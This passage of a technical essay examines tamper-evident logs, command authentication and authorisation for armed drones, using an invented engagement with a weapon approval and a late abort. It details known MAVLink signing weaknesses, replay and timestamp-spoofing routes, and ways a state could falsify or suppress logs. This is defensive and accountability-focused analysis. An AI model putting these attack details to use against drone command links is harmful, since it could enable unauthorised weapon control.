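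An inclusion proof shows that an entry is present but can't show that another is absent, so the state could prove that the approval and the release are in the log without disclosing the abort. An investigator who has entries 2 and 4 can tell from their positions to ask for entry 3, but in a log of a million entries, checking every position means reading the whole log. Crosby and Wallach therefore attach labels to entries and store in each node of the tree a summary of the labels below it. The logger can then answer a request for every abort between 14:00 and 14:05 and prove that it left none out. Someone still has to check the labels, since the station might have labeled the abort as a routine status message.

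### Getting the root out of the owner's hands

A state that keeps two versions of the log has two trees and can produce valid proofs from each. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their checks by showing inconsistent views to different clients, so they treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach instead require clients to pass every new commitment to the auditors immediately, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. In the hypothetical engagement, the operator's console would be a client. The operator would have a personal reason to keep the signed commitment that covers the abort, because it could later show that the abort was real.

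An outside witness makes such comparisons routinely. It stores the size and root of the latest version it has seen. When the owner submits a longer version with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof, signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one. It refuses the root of any version that does not extend the one it has on record. According to transparency.dev, a website about verifiable logs, witnesses working together can ensure that all users see the same history of a log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, calls the services that sign such views cosigners.

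An investigator would accept a root only if enough witnesses had signed it. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, two conflicting versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The witnesses could be a neutral state, a court and a few universities. A treaty scheme that deposits hashes with an international body uses the same idea. The witnesses learn nothing about the log's contents from a 32-byte hash, though a burst of new roots might reveal that an operation is under way. Sending one root every ten minutes, even when nothing has happened, would hide that.

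A timestamping authority has the simpler job of signing the current time together with whatever hash anyone submits. *Spectrum of Liability* (Longo, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a recorder for ships, intended for disputes over whether someone jammed or faked the satellite signals before a grounding. At intervals, the recorder combines the latest hash of every data stream and sends the result to the authority. The signed reply proves that all the data up to that point existed by then. This limits how late the state can invent a version of the log, but the state could still prepare several versions in time and have each one stamped, including one with the abort and one without it.

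A public blockchain replaces the chosen witnesses with a list of hashes kept by a large network of computers. The Agent Flight Recorder, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues for logging AI software agents, groups its entries into batches. For batch *t* it computes a Merkle root *Mₜ* and publishes

*Rₜ* = H(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*)

so a missing batch breaks the sequence. In their tests, the hash chain by itself caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions and missed them at the very last entry, which has no successor to expose the break. Merkle trees closed that gap. Neither caught a single forked history, but with the roots on a blockchain the verifier caught the fork at all ten positions, as it should, since a different history produces a different root.

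Publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these prices from assumed fees and the computing work they measured for each publication on a test network. At one event a second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. Batches of ten take ten seconds but raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95. Logging an event usually caused almost no delay, but the slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was preparing and signing a transaction. On a drone, this work should run on a processor that does not control flight.

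Ten seconds is also a long time in the invented engagement, where the abort arrives only 2.4 seconds after the approval. An owner who controlled the recorder could leave out the abort before the batch closed, and the log would still match every published root.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without first agreeing on whom to trust. They compared the alternatives without building them. Their verifier must get the recorder's genuine identity from the operator, so a state could publish two versions of the log under two identities and decide later which to acknowledge. Telling outsiders the drone's identity before the mission would prevent this, but the state could as easily name witnesses at that point. The blockchain still has an advantage when the two sides of a conflict have no third party that both would accept.

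| Method | What it adds | Whom the investigator has to trust | After hours out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's signature only | Two conflicting signed roots prove misconduct, if anyone compares them | The owner | No change, since no outsider was checking |
| Timestamping authority | A latest possible date for each version | The authority, not to backdate | The date falls hours after the attack |
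| Outside witnesses | A single history that can only grow | Enough witnesses to block a second version | The witnesses accept anything that extends the last root they hold |
| Public blockchain | A lasting public sequence of roots | The network, and whoever vouched for the recorder's identity | One late root covers the whole silent period |

Suppose a drone leaves radio range at 13:00, attacks a preselected target at 14:02 and reconnects at 17:00. Forward security still stops a captor from rewriting old entries during those four hours, but an owner with a copy of the first key could replace the log for the whole period before any outsider saw a root. The ship recorder of Longo and colleagues switches to its own clock when it loses contact, and marks timestamps made in that state. They specify a clock that drifts by at most 8.64 milliseconds a day, or less than 2 milliseconds in four hours,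 which is accurate enough for a dispute about half a second. But an outsider then has to trust that the owner's device had the right time and that nobody backdated its timestamps.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator may also delay publication on purpose, and suggest that outsiders watch for irregular intervals. But drones go silent for sound military reasons, so an irregular interval proves little. To make its explanation more credible, a state could record the planned period of silence in the log and have the witnesses sign the resulting root before take-off. If the drone also copied the witnesses' latest signatures into its next entry, this would show that the entry and all later ones were written after those signatures were made, because nobody could have known them in advance.

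### Events that never reached the log

Everything above concerns entries that the logger accepted. If the station recorded the abort and a witness signed the root, the proofs expose any later deletion by the state. If the station never recorded the abort, every proof still succeeds because the log is intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal for this reason, and Crosby and Wallach assume that clients are trustworthy when they submit an event. An event may be missing because the logger was overloaded, the power failed, the software had a bug, or someone set a filter to discard aborts.

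*Sequence numbers* reveal such losses if the part of the system that creates the event assigns them. Suppose the station's command program numbers the approval 41 and the abort 42 before passing them to the logger. If the logger misses the abort, the next command it records is number 43, which reveals that 42 is missing. If the logger assigned the numbers itself, it would give 42 to the next command and leave no sign of the loss. Longo and colleagues count radio samples at the receiver, and when the receiver drops some, the recorder writes an entry stating where the gap begins and ends. They expect that the other side in a lawsuit may describe even an honest gap as suppression of evidence, and they suggest making the recorder stop when it loses data. The corresponding rule for an armed drone would forbid any weapon release while the recorder is failing, which many commanders would refuse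 to accept in combat.

*Heartbeat entries* record at fixed intervals that the logger is running. If the logger writes one every second, a log with no entries from 14:02:11 to 14:02:19 is missing eight seconds of records. Without heartbeats, the same gap might only mean that nothing happened. Heartbeats do not reveal a filter that discards abort entries and lets everything else through.

*Paired entries* use the fact that one event often ought to appear in two places.

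| Entry | Should match | Innocent explanation if the match is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Drone releases a weapon | Station sends an approval | None for a semi-autonomous weapon, unless the station's logger failed |
| Station sends an abort | Drone receives the abort | The radio lost the message, or the drone no longer existed |
| Drone receives an abort | Station sends the abort | The station's logger failed |
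| Ground crew loads a weapon | Drone releases it or brings it back | The drone was lost |

A filter at the station would leave the abort in the drone's log with no matching entry in the station's log. A state that controls both logs can remove both entries, so pairing works best when separate organisations hold the logs. For example, an ally might relay the radio traffic, or a depot run by another service might count the weapons.

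Releases are much harder to hide than aborts because they leave physical traces. A switch in the rack opens, the drone becomes lighter, and a weapon is missing from the inventory. An accelerometer inside the weapon could also record the moment of separation independently of the drone's computers. An abort is only a brief radio transmission. One way to detect one may be to store the raw radio signal alongside the decoded messages, as the recorder of Longo and colleagues does. An investigator could then decode the signal again and find an abort that the drone's software had discarded, provided the keys to any encryption survived.

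The storage this takes depends on the radio. In their tests, two narrow ship channels needed 0.12 megabytes a second, or about 430 megabytes an hour. A band 3.1 megahertz wide, closer to what a frequency-hopping military radio might use, needed 7.44 megabytes a second, or 27 gigabytes an hour. Hashing and packaging added at most about 3% to the stored volume. The tests used artificial signals on a desktop computer, so they give little evidence of how the method would work under the vibration, heat and limited power of a drone.

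Even a raw recording does not directly prove what was in the air, because someone with access to the antenna cable could feed in a fake signal. Longo and colleagues claim only that "this is exactly what the recorder stored". They recommend adding receivers of a different make, since a forger would then have to deceive all of them consistently.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, to route every action through a protected area of the processor that can prove which software it is running. An outsider could compare that software with a published version and confirm that it contains no filter for aborts. The outsider would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the published code, rather than the owner's word. The method would not cover an action that took another path through the system.

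### The physical recorder

A logger that runs on the same processor as the flight software is exposed to the same faults and intruders. A separate recorder with its own processor can accept data from the flight computer without offering any command to change stored entries. Malicious flight software could still send new false entries, but it could not change earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues describe two systems for ordinary computers, HardLog and OmniLog, that send each event to an external device with non-rewritable storage as the event occurs. The computer has to wait for each write to finish before it proceeds, which slows it considerably under load.

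Write-once memory prevents rewriting, but the state can still replace the whole recorder with one that holds a different history. A private key that never leaves the recorder makes this harder. Longo and colleagues generate such a key inside a security chip, which releases it only if the recorder's hardware and software match measurements that an authority signed at installation. If the state registers the matching public key with outsiders before the mission, a substitute recorder cannot sign as the original.

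Their design assumes that there is no invasive physical tampering and that nobody steals, hides or destroys the recorder after the incident. These assumptions suit a merchant ship better than a weapon. An enemy laboratory may spend months working on a captured drone, and a state that dislikes the contents of a recorder can report that the crash destroyed it.

Airliners and large ships carry recorders with crash-protected memory, and a large military drone could do the same. A small drone may be unable to lift the armour that protects the memory. In a loitering munition, the memory sits next to the warhead, which would probably destroy it on detonation.

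A drone that detects a crash or an opened casing can keep its log secret without destroying the evidence by erasing its keys and leaving the encrypted log in place. A captor then cannot read the log, but headquarters, which has the first key, can read it if it recovers the memory. The erasing circuit needs its own small battery, because a crash may cut the main power. It also needs a trigger that a hard landing does not set off, or the drone will lose its radio keys while it is still in use.

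Expendable vehicles have to send their evidence before they are destroyed. Sending a 32-byte root with a 16-byte MAC every ten seconds would use about 1% of the capacity of the tactical radios described earlier. But if no copy of the entries survives, the root proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover its contents, a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge for their system. The vehicle should therefore send the decisive entries in full and use the root to authenticate any others recovered from the wreckage. A 60-byte entry giving the approval number and release time would take 100 to 130 milliseconds to transmit. A munition that exploded half a second after its final commitment to attack could still send it, although jamming might keep it from arriving.

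### How long a proof lasts

Investigations of wartime attacks can take decades, and cryptographic methods weaken in that time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement does not name the algorithms. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Three days before the disclosure, eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft backed a US government call for everyone to speed up the same move (Anthropic, *Joint statement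 on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

A log's signatures are probably more exposed than its hashes. SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, in some versions from SHA-256, so if a discovery leaves SLH-DSA unharmed, that is some reassurance about hash chains and Merkle trees. It is only partial reassurance, because a log also depends on nobody finding two different entries with the same hash, and SLH-DSA relies on that property much less.

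Evidence can remain verifiable after the method that protected it is broken, if someone renews the protection before then. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) standardised the renewal procedure for archives that must keep signed data for 30 years or more. If a signature method is weakening, the archive hashes the old timestamp and obtains a new one over that hash, signed with a stronger method.

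Suppose an authority stamped the root of the station's log in December 2026, and a second authority stamped that timestamp with a post-quantum signature in March 2027. In 2035 someone publishes a way to forge the first authority's signatures. The state can now forge a flawless December 2026 timestamp for a log that omits the abort. But the March 2027 timestamp covers the genuine one, so it does not match the forgery. An investigator should give no weight to an old timestamp that was not renewed before the break.

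A weakening hash function calls for more work, because a new timestamp over an old hash would protect a value that may now fit two different logs. The archive has to go back to the log itself and hash it again with a new function H′, together with all the earlier timestamps:

*renewed hash* = H′(H′(*log*) ‖ H′(*earlier timestamps*))

It then has the result stamped.

Renewal only works if nobody could forge the old timestamp before the new one existed, and the joint statement shows how uncertain that can be. The two companies are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, and they note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Another party might have found the same weaknesses earlier and said nothing. Gondrom and colleagues anticipated that a method might be weak before anyone announced it. They advise keeping at least two evidence records that use different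 hash functions and authorities with different signature methods, so that one secret discovery does not invalidate both.

Replacement signature schemes can also prove weaker than expected. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers, using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but an archive that had relied on HAWK alone would have had to protect its records again with a different scheme.

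Post-quantum signatures are also large. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, each of which would take the tactical radios four to five seconds to send. A drone on such a link would do better to send roots with short MACs during the flight and leave the long signatures to the witnesses and to its recorder after landing.

Outside witnesses can renew their timestamps without seeing the log if only a signature method has weakened. If the hash function fails, they need the log, which the state holds. A state that wants an attack forgotten could decline to rehash its archive and let the old root lose its value as evidence. Depositing an encrypted copy of the log with the witnesses at the start would prevent this. However, Gondrom and colleagues warn that a timestamp on encrypted data may not prove what the readable data was, because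 a different key might decrypt the same bytes to something else. The deposit would therefore have to include a hash of the key, so that the state could not later supply a different key that produces a log without the abort.

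## Authentication: showing that a command is genuine and recent

An intact log can show that the drone in the invented engagement received an approval just after 14:02:10, but not that the control station sent it. If an enemy transmitter had sent a false approval and the drone had obeyed, the log would contain that approval with correct hashes. The drone has to distinguish genuine approvals from false ones when they arrive.

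Authentication checks a message's source and integrity, but an old message can still pass. An enemy who records a genuine approval can resend it ten minutes later with its valid tag, hoping the drone will treat it as new. Cryptographers call this a replay, and a command link needs a separate freshness check to stop it.

### Secrecy, authenticity and jamming

Encryption, authentication and resistance to jamming protect a link against different things, and a link can have any one of them alone.

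*When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how an attacker can alter a drone's commands when the link is encrypted but not authenticated end to end. A 5G network encrypts the drone's traffic over the air, but the base station decrypts it before passing it on. In the experiments, an attacker who controlled the base station changed a command while it was decrypted, and the drone carried it out while the ground station displayed an apparently normal session. A tag computed at the control station and checked aboard the drone would have exposed the change, because the base station does not hold the key.

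MAVLink's optional signing authenticates messages without encrypting them. Anyone in range can read a signed command, but only a holder of the key can make one. The original proposal, *RFC* (lm, 2013), put authentication ahead of encryption because it would meet most of the safety needs by making a drone obey only its own station and reject replayed commands.

A link can also resist jamming without having cryptographic protection. Some attack drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre back to the operator, and radio jammers have no effect on it. But if the fibre carries plain MAVLink, anyone who gains access to one end can read the traffic and send commands. More commonly, a link has excellent cryptography but a jammer can still block it.

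The best-known failure of secrecy became public in 2009. US forces in Iraq had found hours of Predator drone video on a captured militant's laptop. Militants had recorded it with SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program for capturing satellite downloads, as AFP reported in *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). The word "hacked" in that headline overstates what happened, because there was no evidence that anyone had controlled a drone or interfered with its flight. The Christian Science Monitor made this distinction at the time in *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*. In the invented engagement, an enemy with the same access could have seen that the drone was following the truck and warned the driver, but could not have approved or aborted the attack.

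In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin suggested why the Predator's video was not encrypted. Video encryptors were uncommon when engineers designed the drone in the mid-1990s, and would have added cost and weight. Managing keys would also have been difficult because many ground units received the same broadcast. A simple key scheme would let an enemy who captured one receiver watch the feed, but soldiers using a complex scheme might fail to load the right key and lose video they needed. Bellovin described the choice as a trade-off between lives lost to interception and lives lost to key failures. He also doubted that a weak, short-range signal gave much protection, since a drone at 1,500 metres has a line of sight to receivers almost 140 kilometres away over flat ground.

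A defence official told reporters in December 2009 that the problem had been "taken care of". Three years later, Stars and Stripes cited a report that more than half the Predator and Reaper fleet was still broadcasting without encryption. Weight remained the main obstacle, according to *UAV video remains free to download* (2012), because fitting an encryption box often meant removing other equipment. The Pentagon aimed to finish the work in 2014.

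### MAVLink signing, field by field

According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, a signed MAVLink message carries 13 extra bytes in three fields.

| Field | Size | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link identifier | 8 bits | A number for the channel, such as one of two radios | Stops a replay on a different channel |
| Timestamp | 48 bits | Time since 1 January 2015, in units of 10 microseconds | Stops a replay on the same channel |
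| Tag | 48 bits | Part of a hash over the key and the message | Stops forgery and alteration |

The sender computes the tag as

*tag* = first 48 bits of H(*K* ‖ *header* ‖ *payload* ‖ *checksum* ‖ *link identifier* ‖ *timestamp*)

where H is SHA-256 and *K* is a 32-byte key that the station and the drone share. MAVLink calls the tag a signature, but it is a MAC, since either holder of *K* could have made it. Shelby (2026), in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, describes it as an HMAC, the standard way of building a MAC from a hash function, but the specification gives a simpler construction with a single hash. That construction has a known weakness if the sender reveals the whole hash: an outsider can then compute the correct hash for certain longer messages without knowing the key. Sending only 48 of the 256 bits closes off this shortcut, because the calculation needs all of them.

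The timestamp field is large enough to last about 89 years, until 2104. The approval and the abort in the invented engagement are 1.5 seconds apart, so their timestamps differ by 150,000 units. Each message must have a higher timestamp than the one before it. A receiver discards a signed message in three cases:

- The tag does not match the one the receiver computes.
- The timestamp is older than that of the last message in the same stream, meaning from the same system, component and link identifier.
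- The timestamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's own.

The specification applies the one-minute limit to every signed message in one passage, but only to the first message of a stream in another. Under the second reading, a drone in mid-flight could accept a command of any age, as long as nothing newer had arrived. The specification also calls for rejecting a timestamp smaller than the last one, but doesn't mention an equal one. A careful programmer rejects equal timestamps too, because an exact copy of the latest message would have one.

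An enemy might record the approval of 14:02:10.0 and replay it at 14:02:40, when the drone may be looking at a different vehicle. The drone discards the replayed message because its timestamp is older than the abort's. Replaying it over the drone's second radio also fails. The link identifier is part of the hash, so the enemy can't change it without invalidating the tag, and with the original identifier the drone still checks the message against the original stream's latest timestamp. This works only if the drone keeps one shared record of the latest timestamps for all its channels, as MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* requires.

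The same rule can make the drone reject genuine commands. Two control stations that do not know of each other may pick the same link identifier, and the drone then treats their messages as one stream. Whenever one station's timestamps lag behind the other's, the drone rejects many of the lagging station's correctly signed messages. In the invented engagement, if a supervising officer had a second console, an abort sent from it might fail for this reason alone.

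A forger without the key has to guess the tag, and each guess has a 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of success, or about one in 281 trillion. At 50 attempts a second, a correct guess would take about 180,000 years on average. At a million attempts a second, far more than any radio of this kind could carry, it would still take about nine years. A 48-bit tag is therefore enough against blind guessing over the air, though a longer one, such as the 16-byte tag that Rebolo and colleagues use in their prototype, gives a much larger margin.

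The bandwidth is a bigger concern than the guessing. A link that carries 50 signed messages a second needs

50 × 13 bytes × 8 = 5,200 bits a second

for the signing fields alone. That exceeds the whole 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits a second that Rebolo and colleagues measured on their tactical radio. A single abort is cheap by comparison, since its 13 extra bytes occupy the channel for 21 to 27 milliseconds, and one signed message a second uses only 2% or 3% of the capacity.

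Overloading such a radio also makes its delay less predictable. In tests by Rebolo and colleagues, the delay varied by 50 to 64 milliseconds when they sent 4 or 5 kilobits a second, and by more than 750 milliseconds when they tried to send 15. Signing every routine status report could therefore overload the radio and delay the abort commands that signing is meant to protect.

### How old a command may be

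The abort command was 0.9 seconds old when it reached the drone. A drone using MAVLink's one-minute tolerance would have accepted it, but one using the 400-millisecond window in the prototype by Rebolo and colleagues would have rejected it.

In the actual engagement, this makes no difference to the truck, because the drone had already released its weapon. But if the operator had sent the abort half a second earlier, at 14:02:11.0, it would have arrived at 14:02:11.9, a tenth of a second before the release. The drone would have accepted the abort in time to hold fire under the one-minute rule, but under the 400-millisecond rule it would have rejected a genuine abort and attacked.

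The short window suits the Wi-Fi hop that carried commands to the prototype's vehicle, where messages took 3 to 5 milliseconds, but not the tactical radio between the commander and the station. Half the average round trip on that radio is 420 to 484 milliseconds, so a strict 400-millisecond limit would discard an average message. Rebolo and colleagues report losing no more than about 1.3% of messages on the radio, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit unless they counted messages that arrived but failed the check as delivered. Shelby gives the delay of satellite links as 20 to 600 milliseconds, depending on the orbit, and at the upper end a 400-millisecond window would block every command.

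A drone that remembers the last timestamp rejects copies of messages it has already received, however long the window is. The age limit deals mainly with messages it has not received. An enemy might block the approval timestamped 14:02:10.0, keep a recording and deliver it at 14:02:40. The drone has not received this message before, and if no later message has got through, the ordering rule does not exclude it. With a one-minute tolerance, the drone would act on an approval given half a minute earlier for whatever was in front of the camera at that time. The age limit also matters after a restart, when the drone may have no record of earlier messages.

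A single limit for all commands is a poor compromise, because the two kinds of error have very different consequences for an approval and an abort.

| | Approval | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| The drone obeys an old one | It may attack something the operator never saw | It calls off an attack, which the operator can approve again |
| The drone rejects a genuine one | The attack waits for a fresh approval | The drone attacks against the operator's order |
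| Sensible age limit | Short, but longer than the link's usual delay | Long |

If the age limit for accepting abort commands is generous, an enemy could hold some back and deliver them later to stop attacks. Each abort would work at most once, and only if no newer message had arrived first. A commander might still find this unacceptable when an attack is urgent, for example when the target is a launcher about to fire on a town.

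The road-vehicle system in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) is stricter. It drops any message that fails the timestamp check, without asking for confirmation, because the paper assumes that such a message cannot be a legitimate safety alert. That may be true between two cars on a fast radio link, but on a slow military link, a legitimate abort command can arrive late enough to fail the check. According to the paper, an attacker can still repeat a message within the permitted time, and catching the cleverer cases requires checking whether the content makes sense.

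Rejecting every message older than the last one also causes problems when messages arrive out of order. If an abort takes a slow route and a routine request sent just after it takes a fast one, the drone receives the request first and then discards the abort as out of date. A sliding window avoids this. The drone records which of, say, the last 64 message numbers it has accepted, and accepts any number in that range that it has not yet seen. This lets it accept a delayed abort while still rejecting copies.

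MAVLink's built-in sequence number cannot show that a command is recent, because it runs only from 0 to 255 and, at 50 messages a second, repeats about every five seconds. The MAVLink developer Hamish Willee, replying to Du (2024) in *Some Vulnerabilities about MAVLink Protocol v2.0*, explained that the number exists only to detect lost messages, and that the protocol's designers intended commands to have the same effect however often they arrive. This is true of an abort, so the station can send it several times, each with a new timestamp, to improve the chance that one arrives quickly. But a second copy of an order to release a weapon could release a second weapon.

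The drone can also check that an approval is recent without relying on clocks. It sends the station a random number, called a nonce, which the station includes when computing the approval's tag. Nobody could have computed the tag before the drone chose the nonce, so the approval must be newer than that. The drone has to send the operator a picture of the target anyway, so it can attach the nonce to that picture, which adds very little to the transmission. A separate exchange would add a full round trip, nearly a second on the tactical radio. An abort should not depend on a nonce, because the operator may need to abort when nothing is coming back from the drone.

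Whatever rule the drone uses to accept or reject commands, it should log each command it rejects and the reason. Otherwise, if it rejects an abort, the station's log will show that the abort was sent, the drone's log will have no record of it, and an investigator will probably blame the radio rather than the drone's software.

### Where the protection fails

Many drones apply none of these rules. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) found that MAVLink signing is still not widely used. Signing is off by default, and the US National Vulnerability Database published an entry about this in March 2026. The entry, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), warns that without signing, anyone with access to the link can send a drone any MAVLink message, including ones that open a command shell on its computer. ICS-CERT, the US government team for the security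 of industrial systems, rated the vulnerability critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

PX4, one of the two main open-source flight controllers, leaves message signing disabled until someone loads a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* explains that the open default is intentional, for development and testing, and that whoever builds a drone for real use is responsible for securing it. This division of responsibility is defensible for a free program, but an army that buys cheap drones in a hurry may not know that it has to secure them itself.

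According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, every station, camera and extra computer that communicates with the drone needs the same key for signing, and MAVLink equipment that does not support signing must drop signed messages. PX4 does not allow the key to be changed while the drone is armed, and it cannot replace keys automatically. After losing one drone, a unit would have to bring back every other vehicle that shared its key and load a new key by hand.

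Signing has further weaknesses once it is on:

- PX4 normally saves its latest timestamp only during an orderly shutdown, so pulling out the battery can return the stored value to an old one and weaken the protection against replays.
- Colton, Oracevic and Dilek (2025), in *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol*, defeated the protection without the secret key by exploiting its dependence on satellite time, both in simulation and on real hardware.
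- PX4 accepts a few kinds of message unsigned, including the heartbeat that announces a station's presence, so an outsider can fake them.
- Some control stations accept any passphrase as the source of the key, and a weak one makes the key easy to guess.

MAVLink's specification recommends saving the timestamp at least once a minute, which would remove most of the first weakness. The dependence on satellite time is harder to deal with in a war, where false satellite signals are common. If a drone's clock were as accurate as the one in Longo and colleagues' ship recorder, it could be set before take-off and run without satellite time for the rest of the flight.

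Du also reported that ArduPilot, the other main open-source flight controller, accepted signed commands regardless of their timestamps. A developer pointed out that Du had tested a connection on which ArduPilot deliberately skips the check, as it does for USB cables so that owners who forget a passphrase can recover their drones. Du repeated the test on another connection and got the same result. The developer then suspected a known fault, but the discussion ended without settling the matter. A sound specification is weak evidence that the software on a particular drone implements it correctly. PX4's developers acknowledge that nobody has audited their implementation of signing.

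MAVLink's specification advises programs to remove the link identifier, timestamp and tag from each message before writing it to a telemetry log, so that attackers cannot obtain a large collection of tags to study. This is the most awkward feature for an investigator, because the log of the invented engagement would then contain the approval and the abort without the data needed to check them again. The investigator would have to trust that the drone's software checked them correctly at the time. The 2013 proposal had listed being able to trace a log file to a particular vehicle as a benefit of authentication. A drone could recover that benefit by storing the complete messages in an encrypted, tamper-evident log, where outsiders could not collect the tags.

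MAVLink's developers advise users who need a secure link to send messages through an encrypted radio or network connection. If that connection uses authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with a MAC, it can replace signing. The 5G experiments show that this requires protection all the way from the station to the drone, with no relay decrypting the messages in between.

### What is public about military links

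Almost everything above concerns MAVLink because its developers publish the design. Much less is known about the links of purpose-built military drones.

| Link | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| MAVLink 2 with signing | The whole design and many of its weaknesses | Which military fleets use it |
| OcuSync, on drones from the Chinese maker DJI | That it uses AES-256 encryption | How it authenticates and agrees on keys |
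| HR-5000H, the tactical radio in the prototype tests | Its frequencies, and that it encrypts and resists interception | The structure of what it transmits |
| Predator video | That militants could watch it in 2009 | How the later encryption works |

The secrecy limits even researchers who have the equipment. The manufacturer of the HR-5000H does not disclose how the radio packages data, so Rebolo and colleagues could not calculate how much it transmits for each command. In 2009, the official who confirmed the Predator interceptions would not discuss the efforts to encrypt the link. The US Department of Defense's public policy, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have cybersecurity suited to the consequences of unauthorised interference, but it refers to other documents for the technical requirements.

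Armies keep these designs secret partly because a description of how a radio avoids jamming would help an enemy build a better jammer. The case for secrecy is weaker for authentication, since a good MAC stays secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Closed designs have also turned out weaker than their makers claimed. Shelby cites work by Schiller and others showing that DJI drones broadcast their own and their operators' positions unencrypted, although the company had said otherwise.

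The absence of published flaws in military links is therefore poor evidence that they are either sound or weak, since most known failures come from systems that outsiders could examine. If the state in the invented engagement says that the drone authenticated the approval, an outside investigator needs to see the design or rely on an inspector with clearance to see it.

### When no valid command arrives

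A drone that rejects false commands still needs a rule for what to do when no valid ones arrive. Designers set this lost-link rule in advance, and it takes effect when the drone has received nothing for a set time. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists responses that include ignoring the loss, holding position, returning home, landing and stopping the motors at once. By default, most of PX4's emergency rules make the drone wait in place before it takes the chosen action, so that the operator has a chance to reconnect. Until the set time has passed, a manually steered drone keeps following the last position of the control stick, so the developers advise keeping that time short. The choice is easier for a ground vehicle because it can simply stop. ArduPilot's rule for rovers lets the owner choose between stopping and driving home.

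These rules govern movement but do not cover weapons. If a jammer had cut the link at 14:02:10.5 in the invented engagement, the abort would not have arrived. With a lost-link time of ten seconds, the drone would have turned for home at about 14:02:20, eight seconds after releasing its weapon.

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not to select and engage targets by themselves when the link was lost or degraded, unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. This rule would not have protected the truck, because the operator had already selected it at 14:02:10.0. The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The directive leaves designers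 to decide how long an approval lasts after the link is lost.

One strict method makes permission to fire expire unless the operator keeps renewing it. While the operator holds down a switch, the control station sends a signed permission every quarter of a second, and the drone may fire only if its newest permission is less than 0.8 seconds old. This limit allows for the tactical radio's normal delay of just under half a second. To call off the attack, the operator releases the switch. If the station's and drone's clocks agree, the drone cannot fire more than 0.8 seconds later, even if jamming blocks every message.

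In the invented engagement, whether the drone fired would depend on how quickly the radio delivered the permissions. If they were travelling as slowly as the abort, the newest one aboard at 14:02:12.0 would have been at least 0.9 seconds old, and the drone would not have fired. At the radio's normal speed, the drone would have held a permission sent just before 14:02:11.5 and would have fired half a second after the operator let go. At 60 bytes each, the permissions would use 40 to 50 percent of the radio's capacity.

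The drawback is that an enemy can then prevent every attack by jamming the link. Jamming is widespread in the war in Ukraine, and it has led developers to move functions on board the drones. With terminal guidance, an operator picks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone on course for it after the signal fades. The drones used in Operation Spiderweb are part of the same development. US planners expect similar conditions elsewhere. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The article places human judgement mainly in the decision to authorise force, before the weapon is deployed.

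Moving functions on board reduces the number of commands an enemy can forge or block, but it makes each remaining command more important. A drone that attacks without a link acts on an order it received before the signal failed, perhaps hours earlier, and nobody can send it an abort. Such an order is too old to pass a freshness limit of a second or a minute, so designers can instead include an expiry time and a permitted area in the order, protect both with the tag, and have the drone check them just before it fires. For a long flight under jamming, that check needs a clock and a way of finding position that do not depend on satellites.

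## Authority: showing who gave the command and whether they were entitled to

A tag that covers an order's expiry time and permitted area stops anyone without the key from changing either. It does not show who wrote the order or whether that person had the right to authorise an attack. The 14:02:10.0 approval in the invented engagement would pass every check described so far even if a trainee had sent it from a borrowed console.

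### From a genuine message to a lawful order

Authorisation checks whether an identified sender is entitled to give this command to this vehicle at this time. It assumes that the message is genuine and that the drone has identified the sender, and it does not establish whether the order was lawful.

| The command has | But lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine message | An identified sender | Two consoles share a key, and a correctly tagged approval could have come from either |
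| An identified sender | An authorised sender | The approval carries the signature of a supervisor's console, which has viewing rights only |
| An authorised sender | A lawful order | An operator with firing rights approves the attack knowing that the truck is civilian |

Software aboard the drone can test everything except lawfulness, which depends on facts outside the message, such as who was in the truck and what the operator could have found out in time. An attack can also be lawful but not permitted. For example, a technician without firing rights who attacks an enemy tank breaks the army's rules, although the tank is a lawful target.

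### Who could have made the tag

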